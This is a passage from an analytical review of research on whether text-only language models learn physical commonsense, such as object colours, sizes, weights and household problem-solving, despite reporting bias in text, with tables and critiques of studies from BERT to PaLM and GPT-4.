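The other two constructions can be less informative. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that not all pencils are blue, but doesn't reveal their usual colour. References to individuals show what is possible more than what is typical, and they are also subject to reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme note that people write about a "plane that crashed" much more often than a "plane that landed".

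Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, built a program that used clues in text to estimate how often people do everyday things. "Bob hasn't slept in two days" suggests that people usually sleep more often than that, and "He walked the dog yesterday" suggests that people walk dogs more than once a year. The program combined these clues with explicit phrases such as "every week" to assign each activity a frequency between hourly and yearly. To allow for exaggerations such as "I hadn't slept in weeks", it generally chose the shorter interval unless the longer one was also common.

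Two judges rated 200 of the program's claims from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their average ratings were 2.45 and 2.46, between "lean towards agreement" and "unsure". Claims that assigned "daily" to every activity got 3.06 and 3.51. The comparison is biased towards the program, because the program had discarded activities that didn't seem regular, while the "daily" claims included them. Still, the experiment shows that even a simple program can get some information about ordinary life from complaints about exceptions.

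### Learning from what people leave out

Omissions can also be informative. Gordon and Van Durme describe programs that learn rules from what texts leave out. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen will seldom add that the person was born in Canada, but may well mention a birthplace elsewhere, as in "an Egyptian-born Canadian". A missing birthplace is therefore weak evidence that the person was born in Canada.

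Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned a similar idea into a proof. They considered entailment, in which one sentence guarantees the truth of another, as "I have two cats" guarantees "I have a cat". They assumed that speakers try to be informative and brief, as Grice's maxims recommend, and never gain anything by repeating themselves. For such speakers, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

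p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a text starts with x followed by y, and p(x, end) is the probability that it consists of x alone. Suppose a speaker who has said "I have a cat" is a hundred times as likely to stop as to repeat it. If a speaker who has said "I have two cats" is also a hundred times as likely to stop as to add "I have a cat", then "I have a cat" must be equally redundant in both cases. The formula uses only the probabilities of texts, which a language model learns to estimate.

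A perfect model of such speakers would therefore contain information about entailment, but obtaining it by counting sentences would be impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimated that this would require about ten billion training sentences for four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences, or ten million times the training data of GPT-3. A language model can do better by generalising, but they doubted that existing models estimated the probability of odd repetitions well enough.

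Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. On general datasets, it distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted, because the models assigned entailed sentences a higher probability than the theory expected. This reversal was generally stronger in models that predicted text better.

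The reversal may have occurred because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In samples from six sources, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. Merrill and colleagues calculated that the share would be well under 0.01% if the theory held. Some of these sentences repeated a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer complained about the lemon in a beer and added that it was not an orange. Others summed up an argument. The models' errors could also have contributed.

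This matters for reporting bias because it shows that writers sometimes break Grice's maxim by stating what readers could work out. But entailment covers only part of physical commonsense. "I dropped the glass" makes it likely that the glass broke but doesn't entail it, as "The glass shattered" does.

### Correcting the counts for bananas

To correct for reporting bias, a learner needs to know how often writers mention the colour of bananas of each colour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 90 of 100 bananas are yellow and 10 are green, and writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones. On average, the text will contain 0.9 mentions of yellow bananas and 4 of green ones, so green will appear more than four times as often.

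A learner that knew the mention rates could undo this by division. For yellow, 0.9 / 0.01 is 90, and for green, 4.0 / 0.4 is 10. But a different world could produce the same text:

| | Yellow bananas | Green bananas | Yellow mentioned | Green mentioned | Mentions of yellow | Mentions of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly yellow | 90 | 10 | 1% | 40% | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Half and half | 50 | 50 | 1.8% | 8% | 0.9 | 4.0 |

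No amount of extra text of the same kind would help, because both worlds would still produce the same ratio of mentions. The learner needs to know how much more readily writers mention green than yellow, which is 40 times in the first world and about 4.4 times in the second:

yellow bananas / green bananas = (mentions of yellow / mentions of green) × (mention rate for green / mention rate for yellow)

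The same formula applies to real counts. "Green banana" is about 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana" in Google Books, so yellow bananas outnumber green ones only if writers are more than 4.3 times as likely to mention the colour of a green one. In Westerbeek and colleagues' experiment, speakers were about 5.3 times as likely to name an odd colour as a normal one. That ratio would make about 55% of the bananas yellow, whereas a ratio of 40 would make it 90%. The corrected figure therefore depends on the assumed ratio, and students describing pictures are not a reliable guide to how authors write.

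Other sentences can settle whether most bananas are yellow or half are green. "For once, the shop had green bananas" makes sense if most are yellow, but is odd if half are green. Suppose such sentences are five times as common in a world where most bananas are yellow. A reader who starts out undecided should favour that world by five to one after reading one such sentence, and by 125 to one after three, as long as the writers were not copying each other.

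Merrill and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a similar general result. Any relation between the meanings of sentences leaves a trace in an ideal model, provided that each pair of possible meanings makes some text more or less likely. The same reasoning applies to the two banana worlds, where "green" and "yellow" have the same counts with bananas but many other sentences can differ. The result doesn't show how to find those sentences, or that a real model will learn from them.

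Training encourages a model to use such clues. Knowing that bananas ripen to yellow helps a model predict the next word of "She left the green bananas by the window until they turned". But training does not require the model to work out what share of bananas is yellow, so it could predict this sentence well and still answer a direct question about that share badly.

### What each argument predicts

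Bender and Koller mainly discuss meaning. They mention only in passing that words may not be distributed in text the way things are in the world, and give four-legged dogs as an example. Bisk and colleagues discuss both meaning and facts, and Gordon and Van Durme discuss facts, so the arguments lead to different expectations about tests.

| Argument | Expected result for text-only models |
|---|---|
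| Bender and Koller | They can't match words to objects, and eventually fail at practical problems unlike those in their text |
| Bisk and colleagues | They do badly on looks, texture and force; images help with looks but less with force |
| Merrill and colleagues (2021) | Some errors remain in languages like the ones they constructed, with no prediction about average scores |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Relations among their concepts resemble those among people's concepts, with gaps such as physical appearance |
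| Gordon and Van Durme | They do badly if they rely on frequency, and better if they use sentences that reveal expectations |

Whether a model calls bananas yellow or green doesn't settle Bender and Koller's argument. They accept that models learn a useful reflection of meaning, which could explain a correct answer, and people who know what a banana is can also be wrong about facts. A correct solution to an unfamiliar practical problem would count against their prediction about the bear, but they could still say that the model doesn't know what its words refer to.

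A model's pattern of errors on physical facts is more informative than its overall score. If the model has picked up reporting bias from its training text, its mistakes should favour what people over-report. If the text lacks the information, the mistakes should be less systematic and most common for things that people rarely mention, even indirectly. If the problem is that the model cannot see, images should help most with visible properties, though people born blind learn many facts about colour from language.

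A single success can mislead, whether the test calls for an action or a written answer. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) gives the example of a machine that picks up a red mug when told to. This is some evidence that it has connected the words with the object, but a machine that always picked up the nearest mug might also pass. Similarly, a model that says a dropped glass will break may have learned how glass behaves, or only that "glass" and "break" often appear together. Asking about a glass dropped onto a pillow would help to show which it has learned.

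## Tests of whether text-only models know the properties of objects

Most of the text-only models tested for physical knowledge before 2022 were small by later standards. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 have between about 100 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. By 2022, researchers could test models with up to 540 billion parameters. On colours, the small models did about as well as phrase counts, and the largest ones did far better. Results for size, weight and number are less consistent, partly because a model can fail one test and do well on another that requires the same knowledge.

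### Actions, outcomes and colours in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated some of Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons using language models instead of phrase counts. They used US statistics to estimate how often about 20 actions and events, from blinking to being murdered, occur in an average person's lifetime. They had models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and treated each verb's score as an estimate of how often the event happens. BERT's highest-scoring verbs for this sentence were "killed", "married" and "dying".

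To measure how far these estimates were from reality, they used Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which the usual formula is

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is an action's share of real events and q is its share of the model's scores, or of the mentions in text. D is zero if the shares match. An action that makes up half of real events but only 5% of a model's scores adds about 1.15. The divergence was 2.94 for phrase counts from the web, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. Shwartz and Choi conclude that the models exaggerate very rare events even more than text does.

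The figures support this only weakly. Thinking, breathing and blinking make up about 89% of the real events, so the result depends mostly on three verbs, and the estimate assumes 50,000 thoughts a day, which nobody can really count. The appendix also lists scores of zero for blinking under RoBERTa and GPT-2, which would make the divergence infinite. More fundamentally, a model's score for "The person is ___" reflects how writers finish that sentence. A model could finish it with "dying" and still answer correctly that people breathe more often than they die. Shwartz and Choi accept that such scores are not frequencies, but point out that researchers often use them to judge what is plausible.

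For outcomes, they used COPA, a set of questions about which of two causes or effects is more likely. In one question, a girl finds a bug in her cereal and either loses her appetite or pours milk in the bowl. A program joined each option to the event with phrases such as "As a result" and chose the option that made the sentence more probable under the model. The best of five models, the largest GPT-2, was right 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer. When the models wrote their own outcomes, the results were mixed. After a man turned on a tap, one model wrote that water ran in a steady stream, and another wrote that a fire broke out.

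Shwartz and Choi also tried Gordon and Van Durme's idea that sentences about disconfirmed expectations reveal what normally happens. They added sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", and counted a high probability for one of these as evidence that people normally would lose their appetite. Accuracy fell for four of the five models. In one typical error, a model gave a high probability to a story in which a cook runs out of onions and yet his eyes do not water. Onions and watering eyes go together, but the "not" seems to have had no effect on the model's output. These small models could not use such sentences when a program supplied them, but they might still have learned from similar sentences in their training text that onions make eyes water.

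To test colours, Shwartz and Choi collected Wikipedia sentences in which a colour describes a noun, hid the colour, and had BERT and RoBERTa predict it. The larger versions of the two models were right 56% and 55% of the time, compared with 36% for always choosing the colour that most often goes with the noun. After further training on about 1.2 million such sentences, they reached 70% and 69%. But a prediction counted as right if it matched the colour in the Wikipedia sentence, even when that colour was unusual, such as blue for a cat. Neither model had yellow or green among its top three colours for a sentence about a tasty banana before the extra training, and both ranked green first afterwards.

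### Small models and people's colour ratings

CoDa is a better test because its colours come from people's ratings. Paik and colleagues tested 14 text-only models on it, using hand-written sentences such as "Most bananas are ___" and "This banana is ___". For each object, they kept the sentence that brought the model closest to people's ratings. This choice requires knowing the answers, so it inflates the scores. The table shows the top-1 accuracy of the best version of each type of model.

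| Source | Single-colour (%) | Two to four colours (%) | Any colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | 43.9 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-2 | 40.4 | 29.8 | 40.0 |
| RoBERTa | 42.9 | 33.2 | 36.5 |
| ALBERT | 34.3 | 26.9 | 35.7 |

None of the models did better than the counts on single-colour objects, despite the generous method. Liu and colleagues later tested the larger RoBERTa on all the objects in CoDa, using the same sentence for each. It got 7.3% right, slightly below the 9% expected from guessing.

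Paik and colleagues also compared the models' full rankings of colours with those from people and from books. Agreement, averaged over two measures of rank correlation, was 40 to 43 with people and about 63 with books. They take this as evidence that the models inherited reporting bias, and argue that training on text alone limits what a model can understand.

Another explanation is that the models and the books both favour common colour words. "Black" and "white" are frequent in English, so a model that ranked them highly for every object might agree quite well with book counts without having learned anything about the objects. The models agreed with the books almost equally well on all three groups of objects (63.0 for those like carrots, 63.1 for those like apples and 63.4 for those like shirts), as this explanation would predict. Stronger evidence that the models inherited errors from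 text is that they tended to do worse on objects for which book counts were also misleading. Noisy ratings could partly explain this too, because they would lower the scores of both the models and the book counts on the same objects.

Paik and colleagues report that the models amplified the bias for single-colour objects by 5.23% on average, meaning that their rankings matched people's less closely than the book counts did. This average includes some very small models, and not every model amplified the bias. The best RoBERTa had a rank correlation of 47.8 with people on single-colour objects, compared with 41.7 for the book counts.

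The fixed sentences also didn't reveal everything the models had learned. Paik and colleagues trained a small network on each model's internal vectors, using 311 objects. On other objects, the network's average agreement with people was 54.9 for RoBERTa and 54.0 for GPT-2. Some of the gain over the fixed sentences may come from the network learning which colours are common in CoDa.

### Size, weight and number in small models

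Trained probes gave much better results for size. Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons*, used Verb Physics, a dataset of comparisons such as whether a bed is heavier than a hand. They tested vectors from BERT and from two older methods, GloVe and ELMo. The simplest version of their probe calculates a score for each object:

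score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are the numbers in the object's vector, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that the probe learns from about 100 labelled comparisons. The object with the higher score counts as bigger. If the scores also rank new objects correctly, the vectors must contain information about size that simple arithmetic can extract.

The table shows the accuracy for each property. The baseline uses only how often each word was on the bigger or smaller side in the training comparisons.

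| Property | Baseline (%) | GloVe (%) | ELMo (%) | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 66 | 82 | 82 | 80 |
| Weight | 67 | 82 | 82 | 80 |
| Strength | 66 | 78 | 79 | 75 |
| Rigidity | 60 | 71 | 72 | 71 |
| Speed | 59 | 72 | 76 | 71 |

Almost all the words in this test had also appeared in the training comparisons, so Goel and colleagues tried the probe on Bagherinezhad and colleagues' 486 size comparisons, in which only about a third of the objects had appeared in training. Accuracy was 88% with GloVe, 89% with BERT and 91% with ELMo. Bagherinezhad and colleagues' own method, which combined web text with photographs, had reached 83.5%, but the probe had an advantage because it learned from comparisons that people had labelled. A probe that was given only one of the two words reached between 65% and 74%, since some objects are nearly always the bigger or smaller one. Even so, the result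 is good evidence that vectors from text contain information about size that few writers state directly.

The probes did poorly at recognizing when two objects were about the same size or weight. Across the five properties, a simple probe on BERT's vectors identified only 12% of such pairs. Only a tenth of the training comparisons involved such pairs, and a method that ranks all objects is not suited to spotting near-ties.

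Models may get some of their information about size from numbers in text. *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) trained probes to place objects in one of 12 ranges of length or mass, each about ten times the last. The probe on BERT chose the right range for 42% of lengths and 33% of masses, compared with 24% and 15% for a baseline that gave every object the same answer. The best possible scores were roughly 57% and 54%, because a word such as "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. The ranges counted as correct came from measurements in web text, so the probe could have scored well by reproducing errors in that text.

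The same researchers then trained a version of BERT on text in which every number was in scientific notation, which makes each number's order of magnitude easier to see. They tested probes on Verb Physics without training them on its comparisons. Accuracy was 76%, up from 71% with ordinary BERT. This supports the idea that a model learns an object's size partly from the numbers near its name. The support is limited, because word2vec, a simpler and older method, reached 74% with ordinary numbers.

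Models did worse on exact numbers. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Birds have four legs?!*, tested them on 1,131 sentences such as "A bicycle has ___ tires", with 12 number words to choose from. About a third of the sentences are about everyday objects, and the rest cover subjects such as animals, geometry and units of time. The larger RoBERTa ranked the right number first 46% of the time, BERT 38% and GPT-2 30%. Further training on about 10,500 sentences containing number facts raised RoBERTa's score to 54%. People got 90% right without looking anything up.

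BERT predicted that a bird has four legs. To find out why, Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into the first blank of "a ___ usually has ___ legs". BERT gave "four" an average probability of 39% and "two" 18%, so its answer depended largely on the word "legs" and little on the animal. Reporting bias should produce a different error, favouring unusual numbers, such as one leg for a man. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 46% to 36% when the test included versions with an extra adjective, such as "round" before "wheels".

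### From actions to properties

In the tests above, a model only had to link a property to the name of an object. Forbes and colleagues also tested whether models could link a property to an action, as in their rule that objects that shatter are rigid. They trained BERT further on labelled examples and tested it on new objects. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true pairs it finds. The human scores come from one expert who judged 50 examples of each kind.

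| Link | BERT | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Object and property | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Object and action | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Action and property | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Action and property, with each property counting equally | 0.25 | 0.67 |

BERT matched the expert at linking objects to their properties and uses. It did badly at linking uses to properties, but how badly depends on the scoring method. When all the answers were scored together, BERT was close to the expert. When each property counted equally, it did no better than random guessing (0.26), because it got some properties entirely right and others entirely wrong. Accuracy was highest for properties related to an object's function and generally lower for perceptible ones, such as smoothness.

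Forbes and colleagues attribute the poor result to the fact that writers seldom state such links. They found no clear relation between how often a word appears on the web and how well BERT handled it, and concluded that models would need new designs and that more data would not help. That was a strong conclusion to draw from comparing words within one model, since they didn't test the effect of more data or more parameters.

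### Typical colours in models with up to 540 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues directly tested the effect of model size in three families of text-only models, Google's T5 and PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3. For every object in CoDa, each model completed the same sentence about what colour most examples of the object are known to have. In some tests, five other objects with their correct colours came before the sentence. These examples can show a model what kind of answer to give, but five are too few to teach it the colours of 521 objects.

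The last two columns of the table show rank correlation multiplied by 100, with five examples.

| Source | Parameters (billions) | Top-1, no examples (%) | Top-1, five examples (%) | Agreement with people | Agreement with books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 36.3 | – | 44 | 100 |
| T5 | 0.77 | 21.1 | 17.9 | 21 | 12 |
| T5 | 3 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 48 | 60 |
| T5 | 11 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 53 | 54 |
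| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 25 | 42 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 27.6 | 28.8 | 37 | 52 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 33.6 | 42.4 | 47 | 57 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 55.5 | 63.1 | 62 | 56 |
| PaLM | 8 | 29.6 | 43.8 | 52 | 62 |
| PaLM | 62 | 34.2 | 58.2 | 62 | 61 |
| PaLM | 540 | 42.6 | 64.9 | 66 | 60 |

Accuracy rose with model size in every family. The gains were greatest for single-colour objects, where Paik and colleagues had expected reporting bias to be worst. With five examples, the largest GPT-3 got 82.3% of these right and the largest PaLM 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the book counts. For the remaining objects, the overall figures imply an accuracy of about 51% for GPT-3, 55% for PaLM and 32% for the counts, though top-1 accuracy is a stricter measure for those objects.

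The scores may understate what the models know about single-colour objects. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's errors and judged only one, calling a picnic basket red, to be a clear mistake. The others included calling mangoes yellow, when people had rated them as mostly orange, and sinks white, when people had rated them as mostly grey.

Agreement with people also overtook agreement with books as models grew, but only when the prompt contained examples. Without examples, the largest models' rankings were still closer to the books. The largest GPT-3 scored about 53 for agreement with people and 65 for agreement with books, and the largest PaLM scored about 45 and 66.

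Models' agreement with books was bound to fall as they came to resemble people, because a model that copied people's ratings perfectly would have the same agreement with the books as people do, which is 44. The largest models, at 56 and 60, were still closer to the books than people are. Much of this comparison concerns the order of minor colours, where rank correlation is least informative.

### Whether scale explains the improvement

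The models' training text might have mentioned objects' typical colours more often than Google Books does. Liu and colleagues doubt that the difference could be large enough to raise accuracy to 80%, but they didn't test this. Researchers can check such questions with OLMo, a language model whose training text is public. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often pairs such as "coconut" and "brown" appeared together in OLMo's training data. It found a correlation of 0.42 between these counts and how well a simple linear formula captured each commonsense relation inside the model. This suggests that frequent mention helps a model represent a fact, but it doesn't show what happens when text mentions the wrong colour more often than the right one.

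Large models may also be better at memorising longer passages that state a colour outright, which phrase counts miss. If so, their success would come from better memory for text rather than from working out an unstated fact. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility, and their results can't rule it out.

There is some evidence that large models use more than the link between two words. When Liu and colleagues replaced "most" in the sentence with other words, the largest GPT-3's accuracy changed as follows:

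| Word before the object | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| most | 55.5 |
| all | 49.9 |
| (none) | 46.3 |
| some | 27.3 |
| few | 22.5 |
| no | 14.0 |

If the model had relied only on which colours appear near "carrots", it would have given much the same answers each time. The changes are in the right direction, because orange is a bad answer when the question is what colour few carrots are, but they don't show that the new answers were correct.

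The large and small models were also tested differently. The scores for RoBERTa and GPT-2 come from Paik and colleagues, who chose the best sentence for each object, whereas the larger models were tested with only one sentence. This favoured the small models, so it can't explain why the large ones did better. Wording does affect the scores. Without examples, the largest GPT-3 model's score rose from 55.5% to 62.2% with a different grammatical sentence and fell to 43.4% with one of the ungrammatical ones.

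The versions of GPT-3 differed in training data as well as size. The largest was trained on data up to June 2021, and the smaller ones on data up to October 2019. CoDa came out in October 2021, so its ratings were probably not in the training data for any of them. The dates of PaLM's training data are unknown, but models of different sizes within a family generally share the same data, so PaLM is a better test of scale. With five examples, its accuracy rose from 43.8% for the smallest version to 64.9% for the largest.

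*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* instead attributes the progress in text to large collections of commonsense statements, which researchers built to supply what models lacked. The training data of GPT-3 and PaLM might include such collections. But the smallest PaLM probably had the same text available, so these collections alone can't explain why the larger versions did better.

Even with these caveats, a large model trained on text can name the typical colour of most single-colour objects, so the misleading phrase counts don't set an upper limit on what a model can learn from text. The experiments don't show how much of this knowledge came from direct statements and how much from indirect clues.

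### Weight, size and material at 175 billion parameters

Scores on other properties did not all improve in the same way. *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested OPT, a family of text-only models similar to GPT-3, on eight properties. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. For colour, shape and material, the models chose between two values, such as wood and glass for a guitar. For the other properties, they compared two objects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models were given no examples, averaged over several phrasings.

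| Property | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 70 | 77 | 80 | 83 |
| Material | 82 | 86 | 88 | 85 |
| Shape | 57 | 65 | 63 | 66 |
| Size | 46 | 51 | 58 | 59 |
| Height | 57 | 58 | 55 | 56 |
| Weight | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Temperature | 55 | 51 | 52 | 60 |
| Hardness | 46 | 53 | 52 | 57 |

Even the smallest model did well on material. Li and colleagues suggest this is because phrases that link objects with colours and materials are common in text. Choosing between two options is also much easier than choosing among eleven, as CoDa requires, because a model can rule out glass for a guitar without identifying exactly what the guitar is made of.

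The test of weight may have measured the models' preference for one word rather than their knowledge of weight. The researchers compared the probability of a sentence such as "A hair dryer is heavier than a red Lego brick" with that of the same sentence using the opposite word. The smallest OPT model scored exactly 50% with every phrasing, and the largest scored 50.21% with very little variation. A model that always gave "heavier" the higher probability, whatever the objects, would score 50% on a balanced set of questions. A model that knew nothing about weight but had no fixed preference would also score about 50%, but its scores should vary more from one phrasing to another.

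Results for BERT suggest the same problem. Without examples, BERT and RoBERTa scored about 50% on all eight properties when answering "yes" or "no". After training on only 16 examples, the larger BERT reached 65% on weight. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, a probe trained on BERT's vectors compared sizes and weights with about 80% accuracy. That test used different objects, and many of the pairs differed greatly, such as a bed and a hand. Li and colleagues' heaviest object was a drill weighing about 2.7 pounds, and each pair differed by at least a pound. The method and the objects probably both contributed to BERT's worse results in Li and colleagues' test.

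The hardness questions used the Mohs scale, which geologists use to rank minerals by which ones scratch others, and included comparisons such as pearl with glass. Three people who answered a sample of these questions agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the answers are not really common sense.

The OPT results show that scale did not improve performance equally for every property on this kind of test. Between 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters, scores rose by about six points for colour and eight for size, but fell slightly for height. These results are much weaker evidence that text lacks information about height or weight.

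### Newer text-only models

GPT-3, PaLM and OPT are old by 2026 standards. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of strong, downloadable text-only models on the colour, size, weight, number or material of everyday objects. The nearest recent work is *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which compares models, most of them text-only, with people's ratings of words. One of its two datasets records how strongly people associate each word with touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and sensations inside the body. Such a test can show whether a model links "lemon" with taste, but not whether it has learned that lemons are yellow or how much one weighs.

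This leaves the older failures hard to interpret. In 2020, BERT predicted that birds have four legs, but Liu and colleagues' results show how quickly such errors can disappear as models grow. We can't assume that current text-only models still make these errors, or that they have improved as much on weight as on colour.

A new test would need new questions, because CoDa has been public since 2021 and its ratings could now be in training data. The test's designers would also need to confirm from the developers' reports that the models had not trained on images, because a model that accepts only text might have started as part of a vision-language model. Using both trained probes and direct questions would help to separate what a model has learned from what a particular prompt elicits.

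## Tests of reasoning about physical situations

A model needs only one fact to answer whether glass is brittle, but it has to compare several to say which of four objects is most likely to break when dropped from a balcony. That situation may also never have appeared in its training text. Researchers have written several sets of such questions since 2019. Models can also answer many of these questions in easier ways, so a score means little unless researchers check how the model reached its answers.

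### Household problems in PIQA

Each item in *PIQA* gives a goal and two proposed solutions. In one item, the goal is to find something lost on a carpet. The right solution is to put a hair net over the end of a vacuum cleaner and turn the vacuum on, and the wrong one is to use a solid seal instead, which would block the air.

Bisk and colleagues first asked paid workers to think up tasks and tools freely, but reporting bias dominated the results. The workers kept choosing forks, knives, hammers and drills, and rarely thought of things like shower curtains. The researchers then showed them pages from Instructables, a website where people explain how to make things. Each worker wrote a goal, a solution and a "trick", a similar solution that would fail. In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. Other workers checked the items, and the researchers dropped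 those they disagreed on, which often required expert knowledge.

People who write wrong answers for a test can reveal which answers are wrong through their choice of words. To reduce this problem, Bisk and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 items and had simple classifiers predict the remaining answers from BERT's internal vectors. They discarded items that were too easy to predict. This method can't tell whether a prediction relied on wording or on physical knowledge, so it may also have removed items that were easy because BERT had learned the relevant physical facts.

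The first models tested were all text-only and were trained on about 16,000 of the items. RoBERTa got 77.1% of the test items right, GPT 69.2% and BERT 66.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT probably came last because the researchers had used it to remove easy items. People scored 94.9% on a similar set, but that figure is for the majority vote of workers who had passed a qualifying test, so a typical person might score lower.

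RoBERTa's accuracy varied with the word that differed between the two solutions. It was 90% for "spoon", 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze", but close to 50% for "before", "after", "top" and "bottom". Bisk and colleagues suggest that water is harder than spoons because it has many uses and possible substitutes. They also think unusual materials are difficult for the model. When the goal was to add feet to a coaster, RoBERTa rejected slices of a glue stick in favour of a board held on with zip ties. This is one hand-picked example, and they did not measure accuracy on unusual materials separately.

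Developers still report PIQA scores for newer models. *Global PIQA* (2025), a multilingual successor, cites the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 technical reports as examples. But a high score from a recent model is hard to interpret because the items have been public since 2019.

### Four ways to get the right answer

A recent model could choose the hair net for any of the reasons below.

| Source of the answer | How it would work here | A useful check |
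|---|---|---|
| Physical knowledge | The model links the holes in the net to the flow of air | Replace the net with an unusual material that has holes |
| Memorised item | The training text included the question and its answer | Write new questions and keep them off the web |
| Cues in the wording | "Hair net" sounds more natural than "solid seal" | Reword the question so that the other option is right |
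| Text about the procedure | A page of household tips recommends the same trick | Choose a goal that nobody has written about |

A model that learned the trick from a page of tips knows something true about the world, and people learn such tricks the same way. But the model's answer wouldn't show that it can apply facts to a new situation or work out what writers leave unsaid. Learning from tips is a particularly plausible explanation for correct answers on PIQA because a public website of instructions inspired its items.

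### Reversed questions in PROST

In *PROST*, Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues (2021) tried to rule out wording cues by generating 18,736 questions from 14 templates and providing no training items. The balcony example, in which a person drops a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen, comes from this test. The questions cover ten concepts, including weight, height, and whether things roll, stack or bounce. Each question has four possible answers, which appear in every order.

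The text-only models had up to three billion parameters, and most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Among those tested on all ten concepts, the best version of ALBERT averaged 31.8% and the smallest GPT-2 averaged 23.6%. UnifiedQA, which was trained further on other question-and-answer datasets, reached 46.7% on nine of the concepts. There is no human score for the questions, but nine people agreed completely on how to order the objects by weight, height and circumference.

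The order of the objects had a large effect on accuracy. On average, the models were right 40.0% of the time when the correct object came last in the list and 9.0% of the time when it came third. If a model chooses by position, its answers don't show whether it knows that glass breaks.

The researchers also reversed each question about objects, for example by asking which one is *least* likely to break, with three breakable objects and one that is not. The smaller RoBERTa averaged 45.0% on questions about breaking, well above chance, but its scores on the two versions differed by 89.6 points, so it must have been right about 90% of the time on one version and almost never on the other. A model that always chose something breakable would produce this pattern, since it would be right about "most likely" and wrong about "least likely".

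Further training on PIQA lowered UnifiedQA's score on PROST. If PIQA had taught the model general lessons about objects, the score should have risen. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspect that the model learned PIQA's style and vocabulary instead. However, PIQA's questions have two options and PROST's have four, so the training may have made the model worse at choosing among four options.

They conclude that more text and larger models are unlikely to solve these problems, and that models need other kinds of experience. The results are too limited to support this, because the largest model had only three billion parameters, and text-only models above that size did much better on colours.

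### Rating objects and using them in NEWTON

*NEWTON* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) covers eight properties, such as brittleness, softness and elasticity, for about 700 household objects. At least four people rated each object on each property as low, moderate or high. The researchers kept an object-property pair only if at least three-quarters of its raters chose the same extreme, low or high. They generated 160,000 questions of three kinds from these pairs.

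The table shows the scores of three models. OpenAI designed GPT-4 to accept images, while Flan-T5-XL is a text-only model with three billion parameters.

| Task | Example | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Flan-T5-XL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one object | How easily does a plate break? | 49.7 | 16.4 | 27.5 |
| Choose by property | Which of these four things is softest? | 78.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
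| Choose for a purpose | Which of these four should go at the bottom of a backpack? | 87.7 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored only 50% when rating single objects, compared with 84% for people. This should be the easiest of the three tasks, because the other two also require comparing objects. The rating scale may explain much of the gap. The researchers had removed every pair for which "moderate" might have been the right answer, so a model that chose it out of caution would always be wrong. GPT-4 scored 8.0% when rating the stiffness of single objects but 73.8% when choosing the most or least stiff of four.

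Some models' ratings seem to contain no information. On elasticity, Flan-T5-Base, a smaller text-only model, scored 79.8%, far above GPT-4's 51.3%, while three other models scored exactly 9.3%. The scores of 79.8% and 9.3% add up to 89.1%, which is how often the raters agreed with each other and the highest score a model could get. This would happen if Flan-T5-Base gave every object the same extreme rating and the other three always gave the opposite one.

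The questions about purposes are better evidence that GPT-4 could apply its knowledge, because they don't name the property that matters. For instance, to choose a tool for hammering a nail, a model has to work out that the object must be hard, stiff and not brittle. There are only nine such scenarios, though, and many people have written about packing bags and cushioning fragile gifts. GPT-4 scored worst, at 50.8%, on a scenario about a robot that tosses objects into bins. A person asked which object to remove would choose a fragile one, but the paper's answer key gives one that is springy and hard to break, so some of the GPT-4 answers marked wrong may have been right.

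### The same sentence in two contexts

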